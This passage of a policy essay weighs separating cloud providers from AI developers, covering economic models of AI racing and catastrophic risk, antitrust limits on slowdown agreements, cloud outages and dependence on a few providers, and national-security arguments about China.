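Neither of these models includes developers entering or leaving the market, which is how separation would change the number of developers. Each developer also chooses only once, so it cannot slow down and see whether its rivals follow. Neither model includes a regulator or customers who avoid unsafe products.

Customers can give companies a reason to invest in safety when the harm is ordinary and visible. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models competing businesses that build on one supplier's AI, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Competition generally makes the businesses invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. The supplier may still invest too little, since it does not receive the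 full benefit. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, where this mechanism is much weaker because a developer cannot win customers from its rivals after a disaster that ruins them all.

For catastrophic risks, newer models mostly support the conclusion of Armstrong and colleagues that more competitors are dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and find that dividing it among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner. When there are few firms, the extra resources can also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Past a critical number of firms, they increase it, and firms keep racing even though they expect to end up worse off. Dziuda has suggested that governments might limit the number of competitors and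 support those that remain (UChicago Harris, 2026). Separation could do almost the reverse, by cutting developers off from the hyperscalers' money and perhaps adding competitors.

The assumption that the pool of resources is fixed is questionable, however. Vipra and Korinek argue that fewer competitors may race less, but that they also earn larger profits and can put pressure on suppliers of chips and talent. These firms may therefore build powerful models sooner than a larger number of poorer firms would. If concentration enlarges the pool enough, it could increase the danger even while each firm feels less pressure from rivals. Vipra and Korinek would keep the market open to entrants and regulate the leading developers somewhat like public utilities.

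Another recent model suggests that having few developers is not enough for safety. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing developers cross this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule bound all three to the pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the size of the gap is only illustrative. In the model, adding developers makes each of them more eager to race.

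In Gan's model, most of the haste comes from competition for a commercial prize, at least when the risk of catastrophe is high. A rule that kept developers out of applications could therefore also reduce haste, because winning would be worth less to a developer that could not hope to dominate the products built on its model. The Vanderbilt bill would not have this effect, because it lets one company own both models and applications.

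*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capabilities outpace it. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, they can keep pace with safety research out of self-interest. At levels of danger in between, either outcome is possible, and restraint depends on each firm's threat to start racing if the other does.

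That threat works only if the rival notices. A firm that hides its internal progress can build a lead before the other responds, so Fudenberg and Koh recommend revealing progress before deployment, for example to outside evaluators who work inside the company. Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes racing worse, but the teams in their model choose only once and so cannot reward restraint. Frontier developers release models every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption of repeated choices is more realistic. But their model has only two firms, and with eight there would be more rivals to watch and more chances for one to cheat.

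### The slowdown calls of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Having few developers surely helped, because four people could speak for most frontier AI development in the United States. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give a reason to take such calls seriously, which is that a common rule can benefit every firm by reducing the pressure to keep up. Critics suspected that government intervention would mainly protect the incumbents, which may also be true.

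These statements did not lead to a limit on how fast companies develop AI. Nvidia and five developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Gan describes it as a set of safety controls and audits with no penalties and no restriction on the speed of development. The audits might reduce risk, but each company still has as much to gain from speeding up as before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) had already noted that there was little evidence on whether developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

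Any private agreement on the speed of development would also be subject to antitrust law. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement, but a promise to delay products would be much riskier. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

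In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because a small number of firms makes both a safety agreement and a cartel practical. A legal speed limit would avoid much of this problem, since the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another. It could also bind eight developers as effectively as three, so their number would matter less.

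## National security: dependence on a few providers and competition with China

Supporters and opponents of separation both appeal to national security. Supporters worry that governments, hospitals and banks depend on a handful of cloud and AI companies. Opponents think these companies are America's main advantage over China and that the country would lose this advantage by breaking them up.

### One failure, many customers

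In October 2025 a software bug at AWS disrupted much of the internet. The bug was in the system that maintains the directory other programs use to find DynamoDB, an AWS database, and it erased the database's address in AWS's Northern Virginia region. Other AWS services rely on DynamoDB, so they failed too, which disrupted the services of many companies that use them. Signal stopped working, and Slack and Zoom had trouble, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* The failures lasted 15 hours and 32 minutes. The monitoring service Downdetector received more than 17 million reports of problems at 3,500 organisations, according to *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*.

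Microsoft had a comparable failure in November 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide*). The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported that it lasted 18 hours and blamed a faulty update that overloaded the servers (*الأعطال التقنية تكشف هشاشة اعتماد العالم على شركات الحوسبة السحابية*, 2026). The failure affected police departments, schools, OpenAI and Anthropic, among others (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*).

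Customers could have protected themselves more easily from the AWS outage than from Microsoft's. The version of DynamoDB that copies data across regions was almost unaffected, according to an annotated copy of Amazon's report, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Microsoft's outage was worldwide, so a customer would probably have needed a backup from another company.

The cost of such failures varies widely. Haranas cites an estimate that a high-impact outage costs a business $1.85 million an hour on average, which would come to about $33 million over 18 hours. But in another survey Haranas cites, only 57% of operators said their latest major outage cost more than $100,000.

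A breach can spread in the same way. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge credentials for Microsoft's email service. They broke into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

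### Would customers be safer on their own?

Most customers would probably be less secure if they ran their own servers. Much of the cost of security is fixed, so a company with millions of customers can afford specialists that a county hospital can't. It can also fix a flaw for all its customers at once. *Beyond Economics*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that US agencies already rely on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for secure services. Amazon, for example, runs a separate cloud called GovCloud for sensitive government data.

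However, relying on one provider can improve average security while making the worst failures more harmful. Suppose 100 hospitals run their own servers, and each loses 20 hours of service a year, at different times. If they all move to one cloud that fails for 5 hours a year, each hospital gains 15 hours of service. But all 100 now lose service at the same time, so they can no longer send patients to neighbouring hospitals during an outage.

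Military planners have particular reason to worry about a shared failure, because an enemy could choose when to cause it. Data centres can also be attacked physically. In 2026 drones disrupted an AWS data centre in the Middle East, according to the trade publication CRN. Spreading work over more sites would help against such attacks, whoever owned the sites.

### When everyone uses the same model

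A flawed model could do damage for longer than an outage because people might not notice the flaw. If several banks used the same model to assess loans, and it underestimated one kind of risk, they would all make the same kind of bad loan. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on British financial regulation, points out that no bank can detect or remove this shared dependence on its own. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has also identified dependence on a few suppliers of models and infrastructure as a possible risk to the financial system.

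*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares the danger to a blight in a country that grows a single crop. A bank that used models from two companies might still get less protection than it expected, because developers train similar kinds of models on overlapping data, so the models may make the same mistakes. For this reason, a second cloud is usually a better backup than a second model.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that finance, healthcare and other critical sectors could suffer systemic failures if they relied on a few models and one of them had a problem. It also found little research on predicting or preventing such failures. The 2026 edition has a narrower scope and no separate section on the subject. The danger is plausible, but there is far less evidence for it than for cloud outages.

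### A divested cloud is just as large

Separation by itself would do little to reduce dependence on a few providers. If Amazon sold AWS, the new company would have the same data centres, customers and software as before, and a bug in Northern Virginia would disrupt the same services. An independent Office that rented its servers from Azure would still stop working when Azure did. The number of leading models would not change either.

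Separation could contain some breaches. A hacker who takes over an employee's account at an integrated company may be able to reach its cloud, models and other products, whereas separate companies would have separate accounts and networks. But each company would need its own security team, and some of those teams would be worse than the one they replaced.

Using several clouds addresses the problem more directly. If two clouds each fail for 10 hours a year, at random and independently, a customer that can switch instantly between them would expect both to be down for only

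10 × 10 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 0.011 hours,

or about 41 seconds a year. Real customers would do worse, because switching takes time and failures are not always independent. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers at airports, hospitals and government agencies. A second cloud would not have helped a customer that ran the same security software on both.

Keeping a working backup costs money, and a customer with two clouds has two systems to defend. Portability rules would reduce the cost of moving data between clouds, but someone would still have to pay for the spare capacity. Governments could require backups for hospitals and other critical services without changing who owns the clouds.

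### How a breakup might help China

In CSIS's *Innovation and Antitrust in Competition with China*, James Lewis argues that the United States should not experiment with its most successful companies while competing with China. The argument starts from spending on research and development, which *Beyond Economics* puts at $73.2 billion for Amazon and $35.9 billion for Alphabet in 2022. American businesses together spent $591 billion in 2021, four times as much as the federal government.

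Breaking up a company could reduce the revenue that pays for this research. In *National Security Cannot Be an Afterthought in Antitrust Enforcement*, also from CSIS, Pearl (2026) is concerned about US leadership relative to China. According to Huxiu's detailed Chinese-language summary, *谷歌反垄断案背后* (2026), Pearl thinks foreign customers are crucial because China's home market is larger than America's for many products, so an American company needs sales abroad to reach the same scale. If a breakup drove those customers to Chinese suppliers, they might never come back.

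Meanwhile, Beijing would keep supporting its own companies. *Beyond Economics* says that China invested $40 billion of state funds in its domestic semiconductor market in 2023. Lewis accepts that antitrust action can eventually increase innovation, but fears that China could gain an irreversible lead before then.

These steps are not equally convincing. The research figures show that the companies are rich, but not that separation would make them do less research. Amazon's figure also includes some of the cost of running its technology. Splitting one cloud company into two might force both to pay for the same research, but a standalone AWS would not need to develop a replacement for Nova. The model developer would lose the funding from its parent's profits and have to find other investors. Google could lose more because it designs its chips, data centres and models together. After a split,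 separate companies would have to negotiate over decisions that Google can now make alone.

Chinese companies might not stay integrated either. Alibaba owns both a large cloud business and the Qwen models. The Chinese government fined it $2.8 billion for anticompetitive behaviour in 2021. In 2023, Alibaba planned to spin off its cloud business but cancelled the plan, citing American restrictions on chip exports.

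The fear of permanently losing customers to Chinese companies makes more sense for telecoms networks, which buyers keep for many years, than for AI models. Businesses moved much of their AI spending from OpenAI to Anthropic within about two years. They could move to a Chinese developer and back again just as fast.

Lewis would postpone the experiment with antitrust, but Pearl more modestly recommends that security officials assess each important case before the government decides whether to bring it and what remedy to seek. Companies would have to identify the capability at risk and explain how the case would damage it, instead of just invoking China. Pearl thinks neither concentrated nor fragmented markets are inherently better for national security. Surnow (2026), in *National Security and Competition Policy*, likewise proposes a two-test standard for judging how antitrust actions affect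 security. Pearl's proposal seems sensible, but Huxiu notes that it leaves open who decides when the security and competition assessments disagree.

### Rivalry and divided loyalties

Critics of the China argument reply that protected companies become complacent. *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring* (Ellis and Frederick, 2022), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites the economist Kenneth Arrow, who showed that a monopolist gains less from a new product because it replaces some of the monopolist's existing sales. AT&T's Bell Labs built an answering machine in the 1930s, but AT&T suppressed it for more than 20 years because it feared that people would make fewer calls.

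In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Corrigan (2025) warns of a "digital monoculture" in which a few American developers make similar products and share the same blind spots. Corrigan gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that surprised those developers with cheaper and more efficient models, and also mentions the American carmakers that lost ground to smaller, more efficient Japanese cars in the 1970s.

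However, more competition does not always produce more innovation. Corrigan acknowledges that it can reduce profits so much that companies have less to spend on research. The leading AI developers already compete hard, so they are not much like AT&T when it hid its answering machine. Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's training suggests that American developers have also learned to train more efficiently without a breakup. DeepSeek is better evidence for trying different technical approaches than for separating clouds from models.

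Corrigan points out that a breakup does not destroy a company's engineers or machines, so much of its ability to develop AI would survive in the new companies. This answers the most alarming versions of the China argument, but it doesn't show that the companies would work as well apart.

Critics also doubt that the technology companies are "national champions". In *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech* (2020), Ganesh Sitaraman argued that the companies have their own interests in China and that competition would do more for American innovation than protecting the companies would. Ellis and Frederick cite Google, which opened an AI laboratory in Beijing in 2017 and withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, in 2018, and Amazon, which ran joint innovation centres with the Chinese government. In 2021 twelve former security officials signed a letter opposing antitrust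 bills on national security grounds, and all twelve had ties to big technology companies.

This is a good reason to distrust a company that claims to speak for national security, but a weaker reason for separation. A standalone AWS would have much the same interest in Chinese customers as Amazon has now, and governments can restrict dealings with China directly. Ellis and Frederick were also defending bills on app stores and discrimination on platforms that would not have broken up the companies.

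### The Pentagon and AT&T

The Defense Department has opposed a breakup on national security grounds before. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the Justice Department to drop its antitrust case against AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone network. The military used that network to command its forces and wanted one company to plan and repair it. The Justice Department continued the case, and in 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies. The split took effect in 1984.

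Military communications survived the breakup of AT&T. The government had relied on AT&T to manage them, and afterwards it coordinated with several companies instead. President Reagan created an advisory committee of telecoms executives in 1982, and a joint centre for handling emergencies followed in 1984. The settlement also required the new local companies to provide a single point of contact for national security.

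The effect on the equipment industry is harder to judge. Before the breakup, AT&T's local companies bought mostly from its own manufacturer, Western Electric. Afterwards they could buy from foreign suppliers such as Canada's Northern Telecom (later Nortel). AT&T's equipment business became Lucent, merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006 and now belongs to Finland's Nokia. The United States has no equipment maker comparable to China's Huawei. But the breakup may not be the reason, because Nortel went bankrupt in 2009 even though no antitrust case had broken it up.

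An earlier case against AT&T is at least as relevant. In the 1950s the Defense Department opposed separating Western Electric from AT&T, and the 1956 settlement left them together. The settlement made AT&T license more than 7,800 patents for free and kept it out of other industries. Corrigan cites research that found this increased follow-on innovation outside telecoms by 15%. The settlement therefore supports opening up a dominant company's technology more clearly than it supports breaking the company up, although keeping AT&T out of other industries was also a form of separation.

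Lewis thinks the AT&T breakup is a poor guide because AT&T had no aggressive foreign competitor at the time. This is true of telephone service but less true of equipment. AI companies sell around the world, and their products change much faster than telephone exchanges did, so a badly managed split could do more damage. But the Pentagon's main worry applies less to the cloud, because the 1984 breakup divided a national network among several companies, while separating AWS from Amazon would leave its network intact.

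### The AI investments Google kept

The Google search case is a closer precedent. In 2024 a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The Justice Department then asked the court to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that losing Google's support would help OpenAI and Microsoft.

In March 2025 the department dropped the request. It said evidence from AI companies had persuaded it that a forced sale could have unintended consequences in a fast-changing field. It cited concern about the effect on the AI industry, not competition with China. It asked instead for advance notice of Google's future investments.

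A separation law like the Vanderbilt bill could force the same kind of sale, so the department's change of mind is evidence against forcing a sudden sale. That evidence is weaker for Anthropic today, since Microsoft and Nvidia have also invested in it, but a younger developer with one large investor would be in the position Anthropic described. The department was also choosing a remedy for a monopoly in search. A legislature could decide that conflicts of interest in AI justify more disruption, and could give investors several years to sell.

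Courts have also been reluctant to order breakups. In September 2025, the judge in the search case refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. According to Huxiu, the court considered whether making Google sell Chrome or share data might create security flaws or expose Americans' sensitive data. Pearl approves of this, but thinks the court also needed security experts to assess the effect on competition with China. In September 2026, another federal court refused to break up Google's advertising technology business. It instead ordered Google to share information, make its systems work with competitors' systems and stop favouring its own products.

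### Chinese models in American data centres

In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, so American developers could lose their lead if a disruption slowed them by a year. But separation would probably slow Google much more than OpenAI or Anthropic.

American companies have a much larger lead in the layers beneath the models. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) reports that American companies design nearly all the AI chips installed in data centres, and that China cannot make enough advanced chips even for its own companies. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely in data centres outside China. Feldgoise and colleagues think the rule could widen the gap between American and Chinese models. Separation would leave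 the American lead in the lower layers in place because American companies would still own the chips and data centres.

American infrastructure also helps Chinese models spread. Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, and American companies such as Together AI run them for customers on American chips. At least 16 providers based outside China offer DeepSeek's latest model. Some of the revenue goes back to China. Moonshot AI, for example, requires companies that serve its Kimi K3 model to negotiate terms once their annual sales exceed $20 million.

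Amazon already offers the Chinese model DeepSeek through its Bedrock catalogue, even though it owns Nova and parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic. This weakens the argument that an independent cloud company would be more likely to sell access to Chinese models because it would own no American model to promote. The Vanderbilt bill appears to ban such catalogues, which would end Amazon's sales of DeepSeek, though a standalone AWS could still rent servers to Together AI.

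A neutrality rule could have more effect than separation, because it might stop a cloud company from refusing customers that serve Chinese models. Ellis and Frederick note that one of the bills they defended, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, denied its protections to companies controlled by the Chinese government. A similar exception would not cover Together AI, because it is American. If Congress wanted cloud companies to be free to refuse such customers, it would have to extend the exception to any company that serves Chinese models, whoever owns it.
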